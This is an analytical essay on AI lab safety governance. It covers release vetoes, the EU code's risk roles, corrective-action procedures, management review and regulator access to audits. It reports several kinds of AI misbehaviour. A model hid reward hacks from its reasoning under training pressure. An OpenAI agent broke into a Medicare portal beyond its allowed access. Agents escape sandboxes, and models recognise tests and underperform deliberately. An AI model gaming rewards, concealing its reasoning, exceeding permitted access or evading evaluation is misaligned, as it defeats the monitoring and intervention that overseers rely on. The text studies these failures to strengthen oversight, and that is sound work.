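Other labs' frameworks give the decision to committees or to management in general. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, adds that the board's Safety and Security Committee could "reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the conditions included the committee's authority to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. In one respect this authority is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy, because a public official outside the company has an interest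 in preserving it, but the committee can use it only if it learns about a problem in time.

Google DeepMind's arrangement in 2025 was much less specific about who was responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council, would review and approve plans for responding to a risk. Three councils may bring more expertise than one officer, but if none of them had approved a release, an auditor could not tell from this wording which one had failed to act, or whether a fourth body had been responsible.

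Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a "leadership team" decided whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI's framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners" in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, but a person who manages a risk may have no say in whether a model is released.

Stelling and colleagues looked for a more complete structure when they graded the labs' governance. Their criteria included an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, a central risk team, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk. Anthropic's officer meets much of the first criterion, and OpenAI's committee meets much of the last.

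### The four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides the work among more people. Providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the code to meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 8.1 requires providers of the most advanced models to define and allocate four responsibilities for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from such models. The code describes an allocation that it presumes sufficient, but a company may choose another.

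| Responsibility | The work | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product |
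| Assurance | Giving the supervisory body an independent view of whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assurance where appropriate |

The pattern resembles the "three lines of defence", a model common in finance that Jonas Schuett of GovAI has applied to AI companies. The business units that create a risk are responsible for managing it, specialist risk and compliance staff support and challenge those units, and internal auditors check both. The code places a supervisory body above all three.

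A chief science officer who also serves as the safety officer does not fit this arrangement well. Someone who runs research can own its risks, but the code's presumed arrangement gives support and monitoring to someone else. A company that combines the two jobs would therefore have to defend its allocation of responsibilities on other grounds.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether each person with one of the four responsibilities gets suitable staff, money, information and computing power, so that no officer holds a title without the means to do the job. Computing power rarely appears in older quality standards, but a risk officer at an AI lab can't test a model without it, and the research teams want the same chips.

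The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, offers companies an interpretation of these measures and of a third on risk culture. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It sets out priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. In the legal analysis, proportionality favours letting a small provider combine roles, but *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect, counts against an allocation that exists only on an organisation chart.

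Providers also have to describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, which gives an auditor a text to compare with practice. For each of the four responsibilities, the auditor could ask who holds it, whether that person has a conflicting job, what budget and computing power they received, and when they last reported to the board. The text is easy to write, because METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework that anyone may copy, already has sections on responsibilities and resources where a company could quickly fill in the names.

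### One release under two designs

Suppose a lab must test its weapons filters for 500 hours on the exact model version it releases. The tests are finished and the release is set for Monday. On the Thursday before, engineers retrain the model slightly because it keeps refusing harmless chemistry questions. Repeating the tests would take three weeks, and a competitor is launching on Wednesday.

In the first design, one safety officer has a veto. If the officer hears about the retraining and withholds approval, the release software keeps the model offline on Monday. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this veto to the one each station has before a rocket launch, when the stations answer in turn and a single "no-go" stops the launch.

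The officer may never hear about it, though. The product team's summary reads "filter testing complete", which was true on Wednesday, and an officer with no technical staff has little reason to doubt it. The officer signs and the untested version goes out. Or the officer finds out and refuses to sign, and on Sunday the chief executive appoints an interim officer who will. A rule that only a board committee may remove the officer would make such a replacement harder.

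A veto can also make an officer too cautious. If the company blames the officer for every harmful release and never for a needless delay, refusing is always safer for the officer. Product teams will then call their releases "previews" to avoid asking for approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a later review should judge the decision by whether the evidence was disclosed, the uncertainty stated and the warnings answered in writing, so that the officer can use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

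In the second design, the lab separates the responsibilities as the EU code suggests. The head of product owns the risk, a chief risk officer has a testing team, a board committee oversees both, and internal auditors sample the records. The testers compare version numbers themselves and notice the retraining on Thursday evening. On Friday the chief risk officer objects in writing.

That objection may not stop the release. If the chief risk officer can only advise, the head of product can note the concern, accept the risk and release on Monday. The board committee doesn't meet until two weeks later, and when the auditors arrive in spring, they find a bad decision that was thoroughly documented. Everyone has done their job, but the release went ahead because stopping it was nobody's responsibility. People in separate lines can also become careless by relying on each other. The product team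 may leave the checking to the testers, who may rely on the auditors to catch what they miss.

The two designs fail in different places, so a lab would do well to combine them. The separate lines give the chief risk officer independent information, and the veto lets the officer act on it. The release stays blocked until the chief risk officer approves it, and only the board committee can overrule a refusal, in writing and before the release. This would delay the release by three weeks, and sometimes the delay would prove unnecessary.

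Even this combination could miss the decision that caused the trouble, which was to retrain the model on Thursday. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person to answer for such earlier choices, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. If an agent had retrained the model overnight under an instruction from June, the lab would need to know whose instruction it was.

Either design can also produce an officer who takes the blame but has no authority. Suppose the lab's framework names a head of safety compliance as the owner of the testing requirement, but that person has no testing staff and the release software doesn't require their approval. On Saturday the head of compliance notices the retraining and emails the product team, which releases the model anyway. When harm follows, the head of compliance is on record as the requirement's owner. Under the reasoning in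 the Park case, this person would have a good defence, and prosecutors would look at whoever controlled the release. A company investigating itself may be less careful, and dismissing the head of compliance lets it leave the release process unchanged.

Before anything goes wrong, an auditor can check whether a model can be released without the officer's approval. The release log shows whether this has happened, and a drill with an unapproved dummy release shows whether the software blocks it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than a count of stops. An officer could inflate that number with trivial objections, so the auditor would have to read a few of the cases.

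## Recording failures and correcting their causes

Suppose an auditor reads a lab's release log and finds that a model went online without the safety officer's approval. The lab replies that the officer has since examined the model and is satisfied with it. That may settle the matter for this model, but it doesn't explain how the release software let it through, whether other models got through the same way, or what would prevent it from happening again. The corrective and preventive action (CAPA) procedure that the pump company followed requires a company to answer those questions in writing.

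### From a failure to a closed file

Companies divide the procedure up differently, but a full version has eight steps:

1. Record the nonconformity: which requirement the company failed to meet, what happened, and how anyone knows. Guesses about the cause come later.
2. Contain it. The pump company holds its pumps in the warehouse. A lab might take a model offline or cut an agent's network access.
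3. Grade it by how bad the harm could plausibly be and how likely the failure is to recur. The grade determines how fast people work and who has to hear about it.
4. Find the cause.
5. Correct it, which means repairing the damage and removing the cause.
6. Look for the same cause elsewhere, in other products, teams or sites.
7. Check effectiveness, once the failure has had a fair chance to come back.
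8. Close the file, with a signature from someone who did not carry out the fix.

Investigators often find the cause by asking "why?" repeatedly. At the pump company, the answers lead from the unverified scale to the reminder that went to a former employee. An investigator who stops at "the technician didn't check the sticker" will recommend more training, but the next technician will miss the sticker too. The questioning has no natural end, so most companies stop at a cause they can remove.

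This step is harder at an AI lab. An engineer can check that the pump company's test software now rejects readings from an overdue scale, but no one can inspect a model in the same way to find out why it broke into a server. A lab will therefore often know much more about the permissions that made the break-in possible than about what led the model to attempt it. Fixing the permissions is still worthwhile, but the lab should record that the model's behaviour remains unexplained.

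A company also has to decide which failures should go through all eight steps. If every misspelt label triggered a full investigation, staff would have no time for serious failures, so many companies screen cases first and send only some through the full procedure.

### Correction, corrective action and preventive action

Quality standards distinguish three things that people call a "fix". A correction deals with the failure itself, as when the pump company retests the pumps it passed on the overdue scale. Corrective action removes the cause so that the failure doesn't recur, as the software lock does. Preventive action removes the cause of a failure that hasn't happened yet. The company's other factory would be taking preventive action if it learned of the failure, noticed that its own reminders all go to one person, and installed the lock before any calibration lapsed.

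A lab that blocks one jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) has made a correction. If it reports each such fix as corrective action, which means removing the cause, its records will list many solved problems while the weakness behind them remains.

ISO 9001 dropped its separate clause on preventive action in its 2015 edition. The whole management system is now meant to prevent failures, and the organisation must consider risks when it plans. ISO 13485, the medical device standard, still has separate requirements for corrective and preventive action, each with its own documented procedure. It also requires the company to verify that an action does not make the device less safe or put it in breach of regulations.

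The device standard is the better one for labs to copy here, above all for its check that the remedy does no harm. An auditor can also ask a device maker for its list of preventive actions and the evidence behind each. The ISO 9001 approach would be easier for labs, which already think about risks before they train and release models, but a lab's claim that it considers risk throughout is much harder to check.

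### Philips Respironics and the crumbling foam

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, makes ventilators and machines that hold open the airways of people with sleep apnoea. The company used a polyester-based polyurethane foam to make many of these devices quieter. This foam can break down in hot, humid conditions, and patients may then breathe in black particles or invisible chemicals.

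Inspectors from the FDA, the American medical device regulator, visited the company's plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, between August and November 2021. Their report describes what the company knew and when, though it contains inspectors' observations, not a final ruling by the agency. In October 2015 Respironics emailed its foam supplier about degradation, apparently after hearing from a customer. The next month another Philips business began replacing the affected part in Trilogy ventilators as routine maintenance. Respironics knew about this but documented no investigation. In August 2016 the supplier confirmed the problem, and a laboratory test found that foam of this type held up poorly in humid heat. Another test that November found that other foams did far better.

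Respironics opened a request for a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) on 12 April 2018. Degraded foam had been getting into the motor and air path of returned ventilators, and at least one machine had failed. A review board or its delegate had to approve the request before it became a formal CAPA. That never happened, and the company closed the request on 20 June.

The company graded the hazard poorly. In its health hazard evaluation, it counted 17 complaints and rated harm as unlikely, reasoning that a patient's airways would trap larger particles and the patient would cough them up. That assumes healthy lungs, but these patients needed a machine to breathe. The company also assumed that a humidifier or filter would stop the particles, though the ventilator can run without either.

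The remedy was to replace the foam periodically, but the inspectors found that nobody had verified whether this worked. Respironics also looked for the cause too narrowly, because the file covered only Trilogy ventilators. These accounted for about 30 foam complaints from 2014 to 2017, while the company's other breathing machines accounted for about 80. According to an internal email from August 2018, tests had confirmed the foam's weakness and the company had decided to keep using it in the Trilogy.

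The first formal CAPA, which also covered the sleep apnoea machines, began on 19 June 2019, more than three and a half years after the email to the supplier. Top managers discussed the foam at every management review from January 2020 but took no further corrective action until April 2021. By then the company's own risk assessments had found that degraded foam posed a significant biological risk. An analysis that April found 1,254 confirmed foam complaints since 2014, but omitted seven of the 17 that the company had recorded in 2018. The report also gives a figure of more than 222,000 complaints since 2008, but this comes from a keyword search for words such as "particles", "airway" and "black", and many of those complaints may have had nothing to do with foam.

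Respironics announced the recall on 14 June 2021. It affected about 15 million devices.

On 9 April 2024, a federal court entered a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, against Philips Respironics (FDA, 2024). Under the terms described in FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*, the company may not make or sell machines at the plants concerned, with exceptions for medically necessary devices, until it has completed its repairs, replacements and refunds and the agency confirms that it meets the manufacturing rules. The company also had to hire an independent expert to judge whether its tests of the replacement silicone foam were good enough. This was a sensible precaution because some of the repaired devices had themselves been recalled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics from Manufacturing and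 Distributing*. The same release states that the government's claims are allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

Philips (2026) reports that additional tests of the foam's harm, which the FDA requested in October 2023, confirmed the company's earlier findings. In May 2026, almost five years after the recall, Philips was still testing and repairing ventilators.

The pattern is easier to see now than in 2018, when 17 complaints may have looked like a minor maintenance problem. But the company already had the supplier's confirmation and the laboratory results, and its procedure allowed it to close the file without explaining why that evidence didn't justify a formal investigation. A lab that screens cases before they enter its CAPA procedure should therefore require written reasons for each rejection and have someone review a sample of the rejected cases.

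The records did help inspectors reconstruct six years of missed chances, because Respironics had kept its emails, test reports and closed file, and the law let the inspectors read them.

### A penalty on a model's reasoning as a CAPA record

AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read this text to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might instead change the tests so that the faulty program passes.

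Google measured what can happen when training acts on a model's written reasoning itself, using an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these findings from Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

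Suppose a lab had accidentally put this kind of pressure on the reasoning because a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning text. The table shows how the lab could write up the case as a CAPA, using Google's results as evidence. It marks which entries come from Google and which are invented for illustration.

| Step | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by accident | Illustration |
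| Record | The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Google |
| Contain | The run was small and not part of any production model | Google |
| Contain | The team locks the saved copies of the model so that nobody trains from them | Illustration |
| Grade | High: in a production run, the same error could blind the people monitoring a released model | Illustration |
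| Find the cause of the silence | In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which points to the pressure on the reasoning | Google |
| Find the cause of the error | An engineer reused a scoring script that read the model's whole output | Illustration |
| Correct | The team discards the run and changes the software so that scorers never receive the reasoning | Illustration |
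| Look elsewhere | Another team searches the past year's training runs for the same script | Illustration |
| Check effectiveness | The team repeats the run and counts shortcuts by examining the solutions | Illustration |
| Close | A reviewer from outside the training team signs | Illustration |

The record needs two entries for the cause, one for why the model went quiet and one for how the penalty reached the reasoning. Google's comparison addresses the first but can't show the imaginary lab the second, which the lab has to know to stop it from happening again.

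A manager who measured success by mentions of hacking would have seen a 61% fall and might have closed the case, but that measure would have missed the shortcuts the model didn't mention. As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% rise in suspicious features meant 26% more shortcuts, the model would take 1,260 in the same batch at the end, with about 459 of them silent, about four times as many as before.

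That calculation relies on an assumption that may not hold, because suspicious features suggest hacking but don't prove it. The result also comes from one small run and one comparison. But it is plausible. If a factory fined technicians for every failed pump they recorded, they would soon record fewer failures, and more defective pumps would reach hospitals.

An effectiveness check should therefore use a measure that the remedy can't improve directly. If the remedy acts on what the model writes, the check should examine what the model did. The device standard's rule about harmful remedies would also help here. It would require a lab that penalised talk of shortcuts, in the hope of reducing shortcuts, to show before closing the file that it hadn't just taught the model to stop mentioning them.

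### The Medicare portal and the missing deadline

A lab has less time to study a failure that affects someone else than it has to study a small training run. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such failure from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, without the safeguards that public models usually have. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for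 security tips from the public. Staff there first noticed the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| Total | 92 days |

The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saying much the same. But for at least 29 days OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server that anyone could use without a password, while the people who could close it did not know. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack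 of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. According to the headline, three other government systems were potentially compromised, so it was also urgent to look for the same problem elsewhere.

A company has honest reasons to wait before reporting a breach, such as wanting to confirm that it was real, understand what the agent took and avoid alarming a government over nothing. A two-stage deadline allows for this by requiring a short first notice of whatever the company knows and a full report later. American device makers already have ten working days to report a correction or removal that they make to reduce a health risk. The inspectors at Murrysville found that Respironics had never reported its 2018 foam replacements.

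A single deadline would not have covered all 92 days, because each delay had a different cause. A lab could write a rule for each:

- It searches the logs of every agent with internet access within seven days of the run.
- It notifies an affected outsider within 72 hours of the moment any employee records a suspicion.
- The notice counts only when a named person at the other end has acknowledged it.

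The figures are placeholders, and tight deadlines will produce false alarms. When the clock starts matters more than the exact number of hours. If it starts only when a committee confirms an incident, the committee can keep the lab within its deadline by meeting later. A clock that starts when an employee suspects an incident is harder to delay, but it depends on employees being willing to write down their suspicions.

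### How many clean trials show that a fix worked

After a lab fixes the cause of a failure, it has to decide how much testing is enough to close the record. Suppose an agent sometimes leaves its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it is supposed to work. After the fix, the lab wants to show that this happens in fewer than 1% of tasks.

If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the agent would have a 99% chance of getting through one task without a failure. Its chance of getting through *n* independent tasks without one would be 0.99ⁿ. The lab needs enough tasks to push that chance down to 5% or less:

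0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The lab therefore needs 299 trials without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular agent is safe.

The lab should fix the number of trials in advance. If it runs 299 trials, sees one failure and continues, it needs 473 trials in total with no second failure. If it restarts the count after every failure, it will eventually get 299 trials in a row without a failure from almost any agent.

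The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks meets the requirement comfortably, but has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The requirement may still be too lenient for large-scale use. At a million tasks a day, an agent that just meets it could leave its sandbox almost 10,000 times a day.

For lower rates, the number of trials grows roughly as three divided by the rate:

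| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A lab may be able to afford three million short, automated trials, but not three million realistic attempts at a week-long project. If the failure would be a catastrophe, nobody can run real trials at all. A small test of a rare failure can also mislead. If an agent failed once in 10,000 tasks before the fix, it would get through 299 trials without a failure 97% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The lab would record a successful effectiveness check but would have learned almost nothing about whether the fix worked. For such failures, it does better to change the agent's surroundings so that the failure can't happen, for example by removing its network connection, and then to check that the connection is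 gone.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the lab notices every failure. Three hundred rewordings of one task are closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones. If a lab caught only the shortcuts that a model mentioned, which were 63.6% of the total at the end of Google's run, it would need 470 clean trials to support the claim that 299 would otherwise support. It would also have to know its detection rate to calculate that number.

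Models that behave differently under test cause a worse problem. Developers take this possibility seriously, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks. If an agent misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, and it recognises a test nine times out of ten, only about 30 of 299 trials could reveal anything. Thirty clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 9%. If the agent recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the misbehaviour. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, because it only measures the agent's behaviour under test more precisely.

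The lab can reduce this problem by examining real work. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing past runs. Such a review comes too late to show that a model is safe to release, but it can show that a fix has failed.

### What near misses can add

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a lab can learn from them before a disaster happens. As far as anyone knows, the Medicare breach exposed no patient records. But it showed that an agent with an ordinary research task would break into a government server after another source had denied it access, which OpenAI could not have learned from any number of trials without failures.

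Near misses can also be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, if the safeguards fail independently of each other. Suppose agents leave their sandbox 40 times in a million tasks, and an escape causes real damage only if a monitor and a network block both fail. If the monitor misses one escape in 20 and the block fails one time in 50, multiplying the rates gives one disaster in 25 million tasks, which is too rare for any lab to measure by direct testing.

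But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor and the block fail independently. An agent that escaped by obtaining an administrator's password may be able to switch both off. In the worst case, every such escape would end in disaster, and the rate would be one in 25,000, a thousand times higher. Investigators of a near miss can find this shared weakness by testing whether the remaining barriers would have held against an agent with the same password.

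The number of near misses alone is weak evidence of how safe a lab's agents are. It may fall because agents have become safer, because people have stopped reporting, or because agents have become better at escaping unnoticed. Some catastrophes may also happen without a milder version first. For example, a model that attempts nothing harmful until it can succeed would give the lab no near misses to investigate.

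## Reviewing the system at the top of the company

A corrective action often stalls for reasons outside its owner's control. For example, the effectiveness check may need computing power that a product team has booked, or the repair may delay a launch. Such cases go to management review, a scheduled examination of the quality management system by top management, who control the budget and the release dates. The standards prescribe what the managers must examine and decide.

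### What the standards require

| | ISO 9001 | ISO 13485 |
|---|---|---|
| Input: earlier reviews | Status of earlier actions | Follow-up of earlier actions |
| Input: outside views | Customer satisfaction, feedback from other interested parties | Feedback, complaint handling, reports to regulators |
| Input: performance | Progress on objectives, process and product results, other measurements, suppliers | Monitoring of processes and of products |
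| Input: failures | Nonconformities and corrective actions | Corrective actions and, separately, preventive actions |
| Input: audits | Audit results | Audit results |
| Input: changes | Changes inside and outside the organisation | Changes that could affect the system, new or revised regulations |
| Input: means | Whether resources are adequate, whether actions on risks worked | No separate input |
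| Input: ideas | Opportunities for improvement | Recommendations for improvement |
| Output: decisions on | Improvements, changes to the system, resource needs | Improvements to the system and the product, changes that new regulations require, resource needs |

The ISO 9001 column follows the 2015 edition. The new edition mainly keeps the old requirements and clarifies them, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview by ANSI, the American national standards body.

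At the pump company, the chief executive may want to spend the whole meeting on a new factory. Because the inputs are fixed, the managers must also look at complaints, audit findings and late corrective actions. They must record their decisions, and under ISO 13485 the record must also include the inputs they reviewed, according to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers. This makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody mentioned the expired calibration. Both standards list resource needs among the outputs, since a decision to fix something has little effect if nobody gets the time or money to do it. At the next review, the managers check what happened to those decisions. Auditors look for a direct link between one review's outputs and the next one's inputs, according to ISO 9001 Expert.

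Neither standard specifies how often to hold reviews. RAPS advises device makers to document their review schedule and the reasons for it. An annual review may be enough for a pump factory, but a lab that rewrites its safety policy as often as Anthropic does probably needs one every quarter.

The standards also don't specify how bad a figure has to be before managers must act on it, so top managers at Philips Respironics could discuss the crumbling foam at every review for over a year without taking further corrective action.

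### A one-page review for a lab

A lab can close this gap by attaching a threshold to each figure. Once a figure crosses its threshold, managers must do more than note it: they must provide resources, delay something, change the requirement through change control, or accept the situation in writing with a reason and an end date.

The lab, figures and thresholds below are invented. The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the heads of research, product and internal audit attend the mid-October meeting.

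| Invented figure | This quarter | Last quarter | Threshold that forces a decision | Decision and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue dangerous-capability evaluations | 3 of 26, the oldest 19 days late | 1 of 22, 4 days late | Any evaluation more than 14 days late | No wider access to that model until the test is complete (head of research, 28 October) |
| Open corrective actions by age | 9 under 30 days, 7 from 30 to 90 days, 4 over 90 days | 8, 6 and 0 | Any action open for more than 90 days | Three get computing power for their effectiveness checks; the fourth blocks the next release (chief risk officer, 21 October) |
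| Exceptions granted | 6, of which 4 to the same testing rule | 2, to different rules | Three exceptions to one rule in a quarter | No more exceptions to that rule; a report on whether it needs changing (chief risk officer, 15 November) |
| Safety staff in post against plan | 34 of 44 (77%) | 36 of 42 (86%) | Below 85% | Five engineers move over from product (head of product, 1 November) |
| Actions from earlier reviews | 5 of 7 finished; one has missed two deadlines | 5 of 6 finished | Any action that misses two deadlines | The board's risk committee takes it up (chief executive, 20 October) |

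Read together, the lines suggest a shortage of people, although the first alone could make the evaluation team look slow and the third alone could make the product team look impatient. The plan grew by two posts while the lab lost two staff, and late tests and exceptions both increased. The five engineers would bring staffing to 39 of 44 posts, or 89%, but they may need training before the backlog shrinks.

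The threshold for corrective actions is based on their age because a limit on their number would penalise labs that look harder for failures and so open more corrective actions.

Managers can also get around these thresholds. If they cut the staffing plan from 44 posts to 40, the same 34 people fill exactly 85% of the posts and no decision is required. The page should therefore show the original plan and who changed it. Closing a corrective action and opening a new one for the same problem would reset its age, so the age should be counted from the first record of the failure. Before the meeting, an internal auditor could check a few figures against the underlying files.

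All five lines cross their thresholds here for illustration. In a real lab, that would mean serious trouble or badly chosen thresholds. Managers who have to decide on every line every quarter will soon approve whatever someone has drafted for them.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Among the labs' published procedures, the approval of Anthropic's Risk Reports comes close to a management review, because each report leads to a decision at the top of the company. In its current policy, Anthropic sets out these steps:

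1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company collects internal criticism of the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next.
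4. They promptly send the report, the internal criticism and their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. If the argument from marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

Like a management review, this procedure has required contents, a decision by top managers and a look back. Each report must cover notable changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report, missed safety goals, and decisions to use certain models internally between reports, including whether those decisions still look reasonable.

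The second step goes further than either ISO standard, since neither requires anyone to criticize the material before managers rely on it. The board also receives the criticism along with the report, which gives directors some protection against summaries like the "filter testing complete" that misled the safety officer in the earlier example.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on the marginal-risk argument, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Any formal outside criticism comes only after the two executives have decided.

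A management review examines whether the company's system for keeping its commitments works, whereas a Risk Report is mainly about how dangerous the models are and whether the company should proceed. Anthropic's policy does not require a Risk Report to list overdue evaluations, the age of corrective actions, exceptions or staffing levels. It also does not require the approval to produce a list of actions, with owners, deadlines and resources, for the next report to check one by one.

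The board's quarterly updates and the yearly outside review supply some of this, and the company regularly reviews how it implements the policy. But the policy does not require anyone to consider all of these together. Anthropic's executives may well do so in private meetings.

Anthropic's February report left out contractor platforms that lacked bioweapon filters. A management review with a quarterly count of exceptions might have brought the missing filters to the chief executive's attention, if somebody had recorded them as an exception. If everyone involved regarded the arrangement as normal, the count would have been zero.

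A management review can't replace the Risk Report either, because every figure on the invented page could be within its threshold while the lab prepares to release a dangerous model. A lab could hold the review shortly before its executives approve the report, so that they know how many of the tests it relies on were late, skipped or understaffed.

### Candour and inspection

A useful review contains admissions that could hurt the company in court. A manager who writes that the lab launched before finishing its tests because a competitor was ahead helps colleagues fix the problem, but also gives evidence to anyone who sues.

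For decades the FDA dealt with this by generally not reading companies' internal audit reports. FDA (2007) told staff not to review or copy them in routine inspections of companies with a written quality assurance programme, so that the audits would be "candid and meaningful". The device rules exempted management reviews and supplier audits in the same way. The FDA Group, a consultancy, believes companies recorded problems more candidly as a result.

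The protection had limits. The agency could ask for written certification that a company had carried out its audits and any required corrective action. Inspectors could still read investigations of product failures, and courts and inspectors with the right warrant could obtain the audit reports themselves.

The rules in force since 2 February 2026 no longer contain the exemption. Most of those who commented on this point in the draft had asked the agency to keep it, and several feared that reports would otherwise stop being complete or useful. FDA (2024) rejected the request for several reasons:

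- It wanted to align American rules with those of other countries, where regulators and outside auditors already read these records.
- Companies keep the records anyway, so producing them is not a large burden.
- Its inspectors already had access to much of the underlying material, such as complaints, nonconformities and the corrective actions that followed audits.
- Thorough reviews and audits are fundamental to the "culture of quality" that it expects from companies.

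These answers would address a complaint about workload well, but the objection was about candour. The foreign experience is relevant to that objection because companies that sell abroad have presumably kept writing usable reports even though regulators there can read them. However, the FDA offered no evidence of how frank those reports are.

At a town hall for industry in April, FDA (2026) explained how inspectors would use their new access. They are expected to examine management review and audits in baseline inspections, which cover every area of the system, and before the agency approves certain devices. In other inspections, whether they examine these records depends on what they find. If a design fault has led to a recall, for instance, they may ask how the company audited its design work. They can also read records from before February 2026. Lenz (2026) points out in *Another QMSR Town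 Hall* that inspectors also have more freedom in choosing what to read, because they no longer have to draw a statistical sample. A company can't simply refuse, because the law treats a device as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection, according to FDA's manual for these inspections, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026).

There is little evidence yet of how companies have reacted. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, reports from a conference that the agency had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rules by early May. A lawyer from Johnson & Johnson said there that the company was being "more careful" with the language of internal audits so that they presented the context accurately. Another lawyer thought it too early to know the outcome. More careful language could make an audit report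 more accurate or more evasive, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. In *QMSR Changes and What to Expect*, the consultancy Global Key Solutions advises device makers that it expects auditors to work much more closely with legal departments, but warns that weakening audits to avoid a paper trail would be the worst response.

If a lab's reviews stay closed to outsiders, its head of evaluations can write that the tests were too weak to support a release, and managers can act on the warning without worrying about how it would look in public. But if they ignore it for six months, nobody outside the lab can show that they knew. The old American exemption was tolerable because inspectors could read almost everything else. Outsiders can read very little of what a lab records, so a similar exemption would deny them one of the few documents that bring the evidence together.

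If an inspector can read the reviews, a warning that managers ignored becomes evidence against them. But staff will then share some bad news only in conversations that nobody writes down, and they may write "the evaluation schedule is under review" instead of "three evaluations are overdue". Inspectors can have access to the reviews without the reviews being published. The FDA has confidentiality rules for the records it receives, and a lab's records would need at least as much protection because they may describe ways around the lab's safeguards.

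American drug rules offer a middle course. In its guidance, FDA distinguishes an internal audit from the action that follows it. If a routine audit finds a problem with a mixing step and the company changes the mixing time, inspectors can see the changed procedures and any investigation of the affected batches. Investigations of failures don't count as internal audits.

A lab could draw a similar line. An inspector would see the one-page review, with its figures, thresholds, decisions and owners, along with the test logs and corrective action files. The auditors' working notes and the managers' discussion would stay closed unless a serious incident occurred. Figures are harder to soften than prose because an inspector can check them against the logs, for example by counting overdue evaluations. Managers can more easily hide the reason for a decision in the closed records, so when they accept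 a crossed threshold, they should have to give their reason in the review.

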